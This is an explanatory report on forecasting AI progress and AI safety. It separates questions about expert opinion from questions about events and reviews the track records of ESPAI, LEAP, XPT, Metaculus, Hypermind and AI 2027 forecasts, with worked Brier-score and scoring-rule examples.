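# Forecasting what experts will say about AI safety: track records and base rates

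## What does a question about future expert opinion ask?

AI forecasters ask two kinds of question. A milestone question asks whether or when something will happen in the world. For example, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports an expert panel's spring 2026 estimate of the probability that a major government will restrict the release of an AI model. An expert-opinion question asks what a defined group of experts will say, such as the median answer in a survey or the vote of a panel. Expert-opinion questions are appealing in AI safety because a survey of AI researchers is run every year or so, whereas many of the outcomes at stake are decades away or would leave nobody alive to check the forecast.

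One such question is *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* (2024) on Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events and the price of a bet serves as a probability. Traders bet on the results of the next Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). Researchers who take the survey must assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist at some point, meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divide 100% among five kinds of long-run impact on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". In 2022 the median respondent gave the worst outcome 5%. "Yes" bets win if the median in the next round is higher.

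AI Impacts, a research group, ran ESPAI in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, surveying people who had published at leading AI venues. The 2023 wave received answers from 2,778 researchers (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025, surveys a standing panel at regular intervals. Experts from computer science, economics, industry and policy answer alongside members of the public and superforecasters, who are generalists who were highly accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), 169 experts and superforecasters made forecasts about threats to humanity and debated them.

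### The event, the belief and the record

The Manifold market pays out based only on the median probability that ESPAI's respondents give for HLMI turning out extremely badly for humanity. That median is separate from whether the outcome happens and from how likely AI researchers think it is.

The danger, researchers' worry about it, and the median survey answer can change separately. The danger could grow without researchers noticing, and researchers could grow more worried without shifting the median. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* gives a median of 5% for the "extremely bad" outcome across 2,704 responses, but a mean of 9%, because a minority of respondents wrote much larger numbers. If everyone who had written 30% wrote 60% the next time, the mean would rise but the median would stay the same. For the median to rise above 5%, about half of the respondents have to write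 a number larger than 5. People also like round numbers, so a researcher whose estimate rises from 5% to 6% may well write 5 again.

The record can also change when beliefs don't, if different people answer or the wording differs. ESPAI has other questions that ask about human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. *FAQ*, an account of the survey's methods by Grace, the researcher who leads it, gives 2023 medians of 5% or 10% for those questions, depending on the version. A median of 10% on the wrong question would have looked like a clear "yes" on the Manifold market, so one commenter asked the market's creator to confirm which question would count.

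The record is two steps removed from the event, but Grace's case for caring about it does not depend on researchers being good forecasters. She sees little reason to think their forecasts are highly reliable. However, people had often assumed that nobody who works in AI worries about an existential catastrophe, and the survey answers show that some do. For her purpose, the survey only needs to measure what researchers believe. Someone who wants to use it to judge how dangerous AI is also needs an argument that researchers' beliefs track the danger.

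### How forecasters settle and score a question

To resolve a forecasting question is to settle it by the rule written into it. The rule for the Manifold market named the "next" ESPAI. AI Impacts had run the survey in 2022 and again in 2023, but the market's creator seems to have believed that the 2022 wave was the latest and that another might not come until 2028. The median in the 2023 wave was exactly 5%, not more than 5%, so a trader who thought that wave counted had good reason to bet "no". The price was 80% when one trader began betting that way, and it later fell to 56%. In March 2026, the creator ruled that the 2024 wave would decide the question and extended the deadline to wait for it. The price was then 69%. AI Impacts has since published that wave's results in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

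That argument mattered a lot to the forecast, though it had nothing to do with AI or what researchers think about it. Before the ruling, a trader who found the two readings equally plausible had to halve the probability they gave to a high median in the 2024 wave.

Some milestone questions have resolution rules that rely partly on expert opinion. LEAP panelists forecast whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics. If mathematicians find a solution with AI's help, a majority vote of five specialists will decide whether that help was substantial. The institute will ask them whether AI's contribution was original, important and probably impossible to produce without AI.

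A base rate is how often an outcome has occurred in a set of comparable past cases, called the reference class, which the forecaster chooses. If the reference class is the first three waves of ESPAI, the base rate of a median above 5% for "extremely bad" is zero out of three, because the median was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Three cases are far too few to justify a forecast of 0%. The forecaster could instead count every ESPAI median that might have risen between waves. That class is much larger, but its cases are less similar to the one being forecast, and it may well give a different rate.

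Once questions have resolved, forecasters usually score their predictions with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, counting an outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Suppose someone gives 70% to each of ten events, and seven of them happen. Each of the seven adds 0.3² = 0.09 to the total, and each of the other three adds 0.7² = 0.49, so the score is (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49) / 10 = 0.21. A perfect forecaster gets 0, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

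The forecaster in this example also has perfect calibration, meaning that the stated probabilities match how often the events occur. Of the events given a 70% chance, 70% happened. But the forecaster's score is only 0.04 better than that of someone who always says 50%. Saying 70% about everything doesn't distinguish the seven events that happened from the three that didn't.

### The LEAP question on rapid progress

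The first LEAP report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), did not separate the event, the belief and the record. It stated that "the average expert thinks there is a 23% chance" that by 2030 the state of AI will most closely match a "rapid progress" scenario, in which no freelance software engineer can outperform AI, and autonomous AI researchers compress years of work into days, weeks or months. The other two scenarios were "moderate progress" and "slow progress". Under moderate progress, AI is an effective collaborator that can take on almost any freelance programming job that would occupy an experienced person for up to five days. Under slow progress, it is a capable assistant that can do about half of the jobs that would take such a person eight hours.

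But the institute had asked its panelists "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for the general level of AI progress. The 23% was their average guess at a share of votes, not a probability. The institute will resolve the question by polling the panel in December 2030. A footnote in the report described the question in yet another way, as asking for the probability that panelists would choose each scenario.

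Yarrow Bouchard, a reader of the report, spotted the mismatch. A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum who goes by titotal then worked out what followed from it, by separating three questions that the report had treated as one:

- What is the probability that progress will be rapid?
- What is the probability that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice?
- What percentage of the panel will choose "rapid"?

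The panelists were asked the question about the percentage, but the report's main text presented their answers as answers to the question about progress, and the footnote described the question about the most common choice. After an exchange with titotal, the institute corrected the text, which now says that the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panelists will choose the rapid scenario.

The correction fixed only the description, because nobody knows which question each panelist had in mind when answering. The scenarios ran to about three and a half pages and did not repeat the question at the end. David Mathers, a superforecaster on the panel, admitted that he had misread it. Other panelists probably did too, since the people who wrote the question had mixed up the versions themselves. Murphy and colleagues dropped a separate question about AI in school lessons after finding that respondents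 had read it in opposite ways.

A respondent's forecast of what a panel will say can differ from her forecast of what will happen. Suppose she believes rapid progress has a 23% chance. She thinks that if progress is rapid, there is a 90% chance that the panel will say so. She also suspects that the panel leans towards excitement, and gives it a 20% chance of saying "rapid" if progress is not rapid. The panel can say "rapid" correctly, with probability 0.23 × 0.9 = 0.207, or incorrectly, with probability 0.77 × 0.2 = 0.154. The total is 0.361, so she should answer 36% when asked how likely the panel is to say "rapid". Reporting that figure as her estimate of the chance of rapid progress would overstate her estimate by more than half.

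In general, if *p* is the respondent's belief, *h* the chance that the panel says "rapid" when it is true, and *f* the chance that it says "rapid" when it is false, then

answer = *p* × *h* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

Other assumptions about the panel give other answers, and very different beliefs can sit behind the same one:

| Belief in rapid progress (*p*) | Panel says "rapid" if true (*h*) | Panel says "rapid" if false (*f*) | Answer about the panel |
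|---|---|---|---|
| 23% | 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 23% | 90% | 10% | 28% |
| 23% | 90% | 20% | 36% |
| 4% | 90% | 20% | 23% |
| 33% | 60% | 5% | 23% |

An answer of 23% could come from someone who thinks rapid progress is very unlikely but expects the panel to declare it too readily, or from someone who gives it a one-in-three chance but expects the panel to be reluctant to declare it. titotal notes that when the belief is low, the answer usually overstates it, and this holds for a panel with a moderate rate of false alarms. In the case of the reluctant panel, the answer understates the belief.

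Panelists choose which of three scenarios fits best. Even a panel that never errs can therefore choose "rapid" in a world that falls well short of that scenario's description, because "moderate" fits worse. Bouchard had raised this point separately, and the institute accepted it.

### Why the best answer depends on the scoring rule

Someone forecasting a share of votes who is unsure how progress will go has to combine two possible results into one number. The right way to combine them depends on how the institute will score the answer.

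Keep the same respondent, and read her 90% and 20% as shares of the panel. She sees a 23% chance that 90% of panelists will choose "rapid" and a 77% chance that 20% will. If the score is the squared error, her expected penalty for answering *s* is

0.23 × (0.9 − *s*)² + 0.77 × (0.2 − *s*)²

and the value of *s* that makes this smallest is the mean of the two possibilities, 36%. If the score is the absolute error, her expected penalty is

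0.23 × |0.9 − *s*| + 0.77 × |0.2 − *s*|

If she raises her answer from 20% to 21%, it moves a point closer to the truth in 23% of cases and a point further away in 77%. Her best answer is therefore now 20%, the median of what she expects.

The best answers are 16 points apart even though the beliefs are identical. Absolute error also hides differences in belief. Under that rule, a person who gives rapid progress a 5% chance and a person who gives it a 45% chance should both answer 20%, while anyone who gives it more than a 50% chance should answer 90%.

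titotal runs the same case as a head count, with a panel of 57, and gets 20 members (35%) under squared error and 11 members (20%) under absolute error. The post gives the two possible votes as 49 and 13, but its answers fit 51 and 11, which is what 90% and 20% of 57 come to.

According to Murphy and colleagues, LEAP scores single-number estimates by squared error, so 36% would be this respondent's best reply. Their appendix calls the rule "proper", meaning that people get the best expected score by reporting what they truly believe. That is correct if the belief is her average expectation for the vote, but it doesn't make the number her probability of rapid progress. As titotal says, there is also little reason to expect panelists to do this sort of calculation in the middle of a long survey. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three waves, and each wave had several other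 questions.

### Why ask about the panel at all?

The institute asked about the result of a future poll because a poll produces a definite number. In 2030 people may well disagree about which scenario came to pass. A direct question about the chance of rapid progress would then have no agreed answer, and the institute could neither measure forecasters' accuracy nor pay them for it. Murphy and colleagues cite earlier research in which people forecast more accurately when a proper scoring rule determined their reward. The same wave did include one direct question, on how AI's impact by 2040 would compare with that of past technologies such as electricity, but the institute told panelists that it would never resolve this question because the matter was inherently subjective.

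The institute also trusts the panel as a whole more than any one member. Ezra Karger, one of the report's authors, illustrated this to titotal with the example of Bob, a stubborn expert who will say that the world is closest to the rapid scenario no matter what happens. Bob's own verdict is useless, but he may still have a fair idea of what his colleagues will say. Researchers can ask him to predict their answers and reward him if he is right.

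titotal replies that one question cannot separate Bob's view of AI from his view of the panel. Imagine two people who both answer 50%. One thinks that rapid progress is as likely as not and that the panel will recognize it without fail. The other thinks the panel will answer at random whatever happens. In the formula above, the second person has *h* and *f* both equal to 50%, and *p* then drops out altogether: any belief about AI, from 0% to 100%, produces the same reply.

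This disagreement is largely about what the number is for. The LEAP wording is right for learning how well experts predict one another, because forecasters estimate the same quantity that will settle the question. But the first report used the number as evidence about AI, and it is weak evidence about AI in 2030. Karger also objected that the error did not greatly affect the results, because the report had five main findings and several pieces of evidence for each. titotal granted that this was fair. Still, only a handful of the 18 questions dealt with AI progress broadly, and the institute's own introductory post had cited this one twice.

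titotal's remedy is to ask for more than one number. Panelists would first give their own probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid progress. They would then give the chance of each being the panel's most common choice, and say what share of the panel would agree with them if progress really were rapid, and likewise for the other scenarios. The first answer reveals the belief, and titotal counts the others as scoreable. The conditional one looks harder to score than that. Someone would have to establish whether progress "really" was rapid without relying on the panel, and the lack of any agreed way to do so was the institute's reason for polling the panel in the first place. It would still be useful as a check, since a respondent whose numbers clash has probably misread something.

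By spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute was asking for a probability in at least one question of this type. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a wave in which panelists gave the chance that, before 2100, more than half of the LEAP panel will agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The question defined AGI as a commercially available system that beats a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all the useful non-physical work in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert said 80%. This wording avoids the problem with shares, because a majority either agrees or doesn't. But the question still asks about the panel's opinion, while the heading above the result states that most experts expect AGI before 2100, with no mention of the panel. An expert who was certain that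 such systems would arrive, but doubted that the panel would ever agree to call them AGI, could have answered 10%.

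## How accurate have expert forecasts of AI capabilities been?

Few forecasts about AI safety have come due, so anyone judging them has to rely on the larger record of forecasts about AI capabilities, such as benchmark scores and the tasks machines can do. Those forecasts all concern milestones, which events settle, so none of them tests how well anyone predicts expert opinion.

Expert forecasts of AI capabilities have a mixed record. Experts badly underestimated benchmark scores in 2021 and 2022. But the researchers who answered the first ESPAI in 2016 got the overall pace about right, and a detailed scenario published in 2025 predicted faster progress than occurred. People often sum up this record by saying that experts underestimate AI. For example, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of the dangers of AI, states that AI capabilities "have consistently surprised experts for over a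 decade".

### Thirty-two tasks from the 2016 survey

The 2016 survey covered 32 narrow tasks, such as folding laundry, winning at the computer game StarCraft and writing good Python code. For each task, AI researchers gave the number of years until it would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, Levermore (2023) worked out which tasks AI had done by February 2023.

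The survey counted a task as feasible if one of the best-funded labs could do it within a year of choosing to. To allow for that year, Levermore compared what AI had done six and a half years after the survey with what the researchers had expected to be feasible within five and a half. The researchers' median answers implied about nine tasks, and by Levermore's count AI had done 10.

A Brier score needs a probability for each task. Levermore took the highest of the three probabilities whose date had arrived, or 10% if none had. For example, the researchers gave good Python code a 10% chance after three years and a 50% chance after ten, so it went down as 10%. Levermore's table of verdicts then sorts as follows:

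| Probability used | Tasks | Done by February 2023 | Share done |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 6 | 25% |
| 50% | 7 | 3 | 43% |
| 90% | 1 | 1 | 100% |

A 10% forecast adds 0.81 to the total if AI has done the task and 0.01 if it hasn't. A 50% forecast adds 0.25 either way. The score is therefore

(6 × 0.81 + 18 × 0.01 + 7 × 0.25 + 1 × 0.01) / 32 = 0.21

A forecast of 31% for every task would have scored 0.215, which is practically the same. That comparison is a little unfair to the researchers, because nobody in 2016 knew that AI would do 31% of the tasks. But the researchers themselves expected nine successes, an average of 28% per task, and giving every task that chance scores 0.216. They predicted well how many tasks AI would do, but their views on which ones barely improved the score.

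The researchers had some idea of the order in which the tasks would happen. When Levermore randomly swapped the forecasts among the tasks, the score worsened to 0.31, although the average over all possible swaps would be about 0.27. But a quarter of the tasks in the 10% row happened, and each of those misses worsened the score a lot. Levermore suspected that rounding the probabilities down had made the researchers look less accurate than they were, though this made little difference. Reading each probability off straight lines between the three dates instead gives a score of 0.216.

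The evidence on timing is more favorable to the experts. They would have scored 0.27 if they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected every task 1.5 times sooner. AI progressed faster than they forecast in text and coding, and slower in games and robotics.

### How much one verdict can change the score

Levermore first published a score of 0.19, which looks clearly better than the constant forecast. A reader who was scoring the same forecasts then challenged several verdicts in the comments on *Scoring forecasts*, and Levermore changed two of them. The verdict on StarCraft changed to failure because the best system had beaten 99.8% of players but not the champions. Levermore also changed the verdict on explaining a computer's game play to success, partly because ChatGPT could explain its moves.

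The total stayed at 10, and the StarCraft verdict didn't affect the score because a 50% forecast scores the same either way. The other task accounted for the whole change from 0.19 to 0.21, which erased nearly all of the researchers' advantage over someone who says 31% every time.

Another disputed task was writing a high-school history essay that would get high marks. Levermore had found no fully AI-written essay that earned them, but said it would be reasonable to count the abilities of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, released around the cutoff. Counting this task as a success would make 11 successes and a score of 0.24, worse than the 0.226 from forecasting the new success rate for every task.

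Forecasts of when a task will be "feasible" are also hard to score. The survey's instructions were to ignore whether labs would choose to do a task, and researchers thought AI would very probably be able to beat people at the game Angry Birds by 2023. Levermore marked this forecast as a failure because no lab had shown it, but noted that no lab seemed to have seriously tried.

Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged the researchers' expectations "just right". That is fair for the total number of tasks, but the next wave of ESPAI casts some doubt on how much the researchers understood. In mid-2022, they still expected several tasks to take years, but ChatGPT could do them by the end of that year. Levermore's critic also found at least one task that AI had clearly done before the survey went out, and concluded that the 2016 group had been lucky. Levermore agreed that the 2022 respondents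 seemed poorly informed about recent developments in their field.

Ten years have now passed since the 2016 forecasts, but nobody appears to have published a new scoring of them. The median forecast for 28 of the 32 tasks was ten years or less, so a new scoring would cover far more 50% forecasts than the seven available to Levermore.

### The benchmark surprises

The best-known evidence of underestimation comes from a contest that Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor, commissioned in 2021. Forecasters on the forecasting platform Hypermind predicted what the best AI scores would be in June of each year from 2022 to 2025 on four benchmarks, one of which measured robustness. The two that attracted the most attention were MATH, made up of mathematics contest problems, and MMLU, made up of multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level.

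The forecasters expected the top score on MATH to be 12.7% in June 2022. It was 50.3%, because a single model, Minerva, had raised the record from about 7%. The MMLU result also fell far outside the range they had considered likely. One participant later recalled that the contest's software had limited how wide that range could be, which may explain part of the miss.

Steinhardt then made his own forecasts for June 2023, which were much more accurate. The MATH score was 69.6%, slightly below what he expected (the 41st percentile of his predicted distribution), and the MMLU score was at his 66th percentile. Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, did slightly better than he did. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH, but their MMLU predictions were again far too low.

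*The AI Risk Spectrum* adds that experts underestimated progress even more than the forecasters did. Steinhardt had that impression in 2022 from informal conversations, but he reversed it a year later after looking at experts' written forecasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) accordingly reports that machine learning researchers improved in the second year while superforecasters kept underestimating progress. The evidence for that improvement is slim because it is largely one professor's forecasts on two benchmarks. Steinhardt also suspected that experts who register forecasts are more likely to be right.

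The XPT provides a larger group of forecasters. Its participants made their predictions between June and October 2022, and by mid-2025 the outcomes of 38 of its 172 questions were known. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong...?*, the Forecasting Research Institute lists the probabilities that the two groups gave to what AI went on to achieve:

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
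|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups expected much less progress than occurred. Better language models drove all four results, so a forecaster who underestimated language models in 2022 would have been wrong on every row. The four errors are therefore not independent.

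### Compute, publications and money

Forecasters have been less cautious on some other questions about AI. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, commissioned 111 questions about AI progress on Metaculus in 2019, and *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analyzed the 69 that had resolved. For each question, Prieto checked the percentile of Metaculus's predicted distribution at which the result fell. If the forecasts were unbiased, these percentiles should be spread evenly from 0 to 100, and across all 69 questions they were consistent with that.

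The even spread hid errors in opposite directions. AI did better on benchmarks than Metaculus predicted, while computing power and the number of research papers grew more slowly than predicted. Forecasts of economic indicators had a slight tendency to be too high, but this could have been chance. Whether the forecasts look biased overall therefore depends on the mix of questions. For example, a tournament with only benchmark questions would have supported the view that forecasters underestimate AI.

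Prieto doubts that some of the other questions are very informative about AI. For instance, the forecasters predicted the power of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, but these mostly run numerical simulations, and some of the fastest have no graphics chips. Most of the questions also resolved before or soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

Metaculus's AI forecasts were not very accurate in either direction. Prieto graded them with a logarithmic score, where higher is better and zero is what a forecast would get by treating every value in the permitted range as equally likely. They averaged 0.70, against 2.17 for all the site's questions that asked for a number or date. About 70% scored above zero. Forecasts that were too optimistic were usually far too optimistic, with the result more likely to fall below their 10th percentile than between their 10th and 50th. Prieto found no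 sign that forecasts made further ahead were worse.

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) scores the scenario's numerical predictions by pace, where 1 means that events are on schedule and 0.5 means that they are moving half as fast as predicted. It puts the overall pace at about 0.65.

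The clearest miss was on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. The scenario had the best score rising from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but the actual best score was only 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October, rather than in June as in the scenario. Its annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion.

The figure of 0.65 gives each category of prediction equal weight. A plain average of the 15 individual predictions is 0.75, because seven of them concern computing power, which grew mostly as expected. In August 2026 the group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised the estimated pace to between 0.7 and 0.9. It also dropped the predictions about benchmarks in mid-2025, including the big miss on SWE-bench, so the new figure isn't directly comparable with the old one. In both cases the people who made the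 predictions also graded them.

In the scenario, an AI outperforms the best human coders in March 2027, but Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's creators, had a median date of 2030 for this. Treating the scenario as its creators' best guess would therefore be a mistake, and progress slower than the scenario's could still be as fast as Lifland expected.

### Do experts underestimate AI?

| Forecasts | Who made them | Number of questions | What happened |
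|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 ESPAI, scored in 2023 | AI researchers | 32 | About as much progress as expected |
| MATH and MMLU for June 2022 | Hypermind forecasters | 2 | Much more progress |
| MATH and MMLU for June 2023 | Steinhardt, Metaculus users, Hypermind forecasters | 2 | Close to expected for Steinhardt and Metaculus; far more on MMLU for Hypermind |
| XPT questions on AI achievements | Experts and superforecasters | 4 | Much more progress |
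| Metaculus AI tournament | Metaculus users | 69 | More on benchmarks, less on computing power and publications |
| *AI 2027*, graded in early 2026 | AI Futures Project | 15 | Less progress |

Experts tended to underestimate AI in the benchmark forecasts they made in 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT, but this comparison shows that they do not do so as a general rule.

The differences among the other records are harder to explain, because the forecasters, dates and kinds of question all change from row to row. The Metaculus tournament is the best evidence that the kind of question matters, since Metaculus users forecast too low on benchmarks and too high on publications. The choice of forecasters matters too. The AI Futures Project expected unusually fast progress, so it is not surprising that actual progress was slower than in its scenario. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI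 progress?* covers a survey of 421 people who mostly shared that outlook. Their median forecasts were close on most benchmarks, but they underestimated AI companies' revenue by half.

### Experts or superforecasters?

Across all 38 resolved XPT questions, neither experts nor superforecasters were more accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. On the four AI achievements in the earlier table, however, experts gave the actual outcomes about two and a half times as much probability as superforecasters did.

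That might mean that AI experts know AI better, or that experts expect more from any technology they work on. The XPT's climate questions point towards the second explanation. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median forecast was 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. Experts were also further off on the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, which was $7.50 per kilogram. They had expected $3.50, and superforecasters $4.50. A habit of expecting rapid change makes forecasts more accurate in fast-moving fields but less accurate in others.

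A forecaster also can't count on superforecasters to remain more cautious than experts. In the first three waves of LEAP, in 2025, Murphy and colleagues found that superforecasters expected slightly less progress than experts did. By spring 2026, superforecasters expected faster progress on at least one measure. The Forecasting Research Institute asked both groups when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median superforecaster said 2028 and the median expert said 2030.

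In the XPT, individual forecasters of both kinds failed to beat a formula that predicted no change or one that continued the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the no-change formula but not the trend formula. The formulas had an advantage because many questions were about unlikely events or quantities that change slowly.

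Extrapolating trends has also worked for AI's own forecasting ability. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the Forecasting Research Institute compared language models with superforecasters on ForecastBench, a set of forecasting questions. The best model had a Brier score of 0.101 and the superforecasters 0.081 (lower is better). Models were improving by about 0.016 a year, and the institute projected that they would match the superforecasters in late 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. It has since reported, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, that this has probably happened. It isn't certain because the superforecasters last made predictions for the benchmark in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical estimate of how they would do now.

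The correlations between XPT participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero, so these records don't help readers choose whom to trust about catastrophe.

### The first LEAP forecasts to come due

Most LEAP questions have deadlines in 2027 or later, but events have already overtaken some forecasts. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), which ran that August and September, the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance by 2040 below 30%.

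On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). If LEAP's five specialists judge that Claude helped substantially, the three median forecasts will have squared errors of 0.81, 0.64 and 0.16. All three errors would come from a single surprise, and a well-calibrated forecaster should see one in ten of their 10% forecasts come true.

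Another forecast was of how long a software task AI could complete with 80% success, with length measured by the time the task takes a human expert. METR, an organization that tests AI models, put this figure at 1.5 hours when LEAP's spring 2026 survey opened on April 20. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The forecasts will be judged against the highest figure reached by the end of December, so the experts' median can turn out at most about 0.3 hours too high, but it could be too low by any amount.

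Forecasters outside the panel had similar trouble. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviews predictions its author, an AI forecaster, made in mid-January. One, for METR's other measure (the length of tasks that AI completes half the time), already seemed clearly too conservative by early March.

These early results will tend to make forecasters look too cautious, whatever their real accuracy, because a question can resolve as soon as AI reaches a milestone earlier than forecast, but usually stays open until its deadline if AI is slower than expected. For much of LEAP, that deadline is 2030 or 2040.

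## How accurate have forecasts of AI safety milestones been?

Few forecasts about AI safety have reached their deadlines, and even fewer have a published score. Some are about whether a safety method will reach a target, such as an image classifier withstanding a certain share of attacks. Others are about whether AI will cross a danger threshold, such as a company judging that its model could help a novice make a biological weapon. AI developers have also announced dates by which they hope to solve safety problems, and people often quote these as if they were forecasts.

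Forecasters expected too much progress in the one clear case about a safety method, but mostly too little on danger thresholds, so a single average over all of these forecasts would hide the errors. A danger threshold measures what AI can do, so forecasting one wrongly is more like underestimating a benchmark score than misjudging safety research.

### A robustness record that stood still

The case about a safety method comes from the 2021 Hypermind contest. One of its four benchmarks was adversarially robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs that a model sorts into ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. In the standard test, an attacker may shift each pixel's color values by up to 8 steps on a scale of 255, a change people usually can't see. Robust accuracy is the percentage of photographs the model still classifies correctly after the attacker has searched for a change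 that fools it. An ordinarily trained model classifies about 95% of the unaltered photographs correctly and 0% under attack.

The forecasters expected the best robust accuracy to be 70.4% in June 2022, but it was 66.6%. This was the only one of the four benchmarks where AI did worse than forecast. Steinhardt, who commissioned the contest, found the result somewhat worrying because it suggested that safety was advancing slowly while capabilities advanced quickly.

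But the miss was small, and the result lay inside the forecasters' 90% interval, unlike the results on MATH and MMLU. The 60 to 70 participants also had little reason to work hard on the forecast, since the prize money came to about $20 per person per question.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests defenses like these with a standard set of attacks called AutoAttack, and lowers a defense's score if someone finds a stronger attack. A listing of its CIFAR-10 entries from 2024, sorted by year of publication, looks like this:

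| Year | Best new defense | Record so far |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.0% | 44.0% |
| 2019 | 59.5% | 59.5% |
| 2020 | 65.9% | 65.9% |
| 2021 | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| 2022 | 65.8% | 66.6% |
| 2023 | 71.1% | 71.1% |
| 2024 (part) | 69.7% | 71.1% |

The 66.6% record was set in March 2021, before the contest's forecasters made their predictions that August. They expected a gain of almost four points in ten months, but there was none, so a forecast of no change would have been exactly right. Their forecast was not unreasonable, given a gain of more than six points in 2020, but progress had already slowed by the time they made it.

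In 2023, two papers raised the robustness record above 70%, reaching the level forecast for June 2022 about a year late. Both used models trained on an extra 50 million synthetic images, so better image generators probably contributed to the gain.

The contest result that people remember is from the year when the robustness record didn't change. Steinhardt's review of the contest's second year covered only MATH and MMLU, and nobody appears to have published a score for the robustness forecasts for 2023, 2024 and 2025.

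### Scores that can fall

A model's robust accuracy score holds only until someone finds a better attack, unlike its score on a mathematics benchmark, and this matters when forecasting it.

One defense from late 2021, built on a technique called a stable neural ODE, scored 71.3% against AutoAttack, which would have beaten the forecast of 70.4% half a year early. But RobustBench flagged the evaluation as potentially unreliable, and a further attack, which reused images that had fooled a different model, lowered the score to 64.2%. Several other defenses on the list kept less than 2% of their accuracy when RobustBench tested them.

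Whether the contest's forecasters were too optimistic or too pessimistic about robustness depended on how hard people had tried to break one defense. The stricter figure is the right one to use. Still, forecasters should expect a higher robustness figure if they think a question will resolve soon after a method is announced than if they expect a long period of attacks first.

Metaculus has hosted a question on a harder version of the problem, *When will image recognition be made robust against unrestricted adversaries?*, since March 2019. It drew 79 forecasters, whose median date was October 6, 2026. "Unrestricted" means that the attacker isn't limited to small changes. Google Research's *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* describes a contest on the same problem, in which the attacker could submit any input and the goal was a model that never makes a confident mistake.

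That median date already looked optimistic in 2024, when the best defense on the easier CIFAR-10 test still failed on 29% of photographs. But the forecasters had given substantial probability to later dates. When 77 people had answered, the Metaculus median was August 2026, with a 25% chance of a date before late July 2024 and a 25% chance of one after early July 2029, including 16.7% after the question's closing date at the end of 2030.

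A missed median is weak evidence against a forecast like this, because half of events should happen after their median dates. A miss does, however, change the odds for the remaining years. If the problem is still unsolved at the median date, half of the original probability is left, and the 16.7% chance of no solution by the end of 2030 makes up a third of it. Someone who accepted these numbers would then raise that chance to 33%.

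### Will OpenAI's risk ratings rise?

The best record on danger thresholds comes from a survey by AI Digest, a website that publishes explainers and demonstrations of AI. The survey was open from November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025, every question was optional, and 421 respondents remained after filtering (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). OpenAI announced its o3 model partway through, so some people answered with much better information than others.

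These respondents were generally less senior than the researchers in ESPAI. According to Epoch AI, most found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X. Some professional or academic experience in AI was reported by 73%, of whom four-fifths had five years or less. Three-quarters of respondents gave more than a 10% chance that high-level machine intelligence would turn out extremely badly, while the median in ESPAI was 5%. They were therefore a likely group to overestimate how soon AI would become dangerous.

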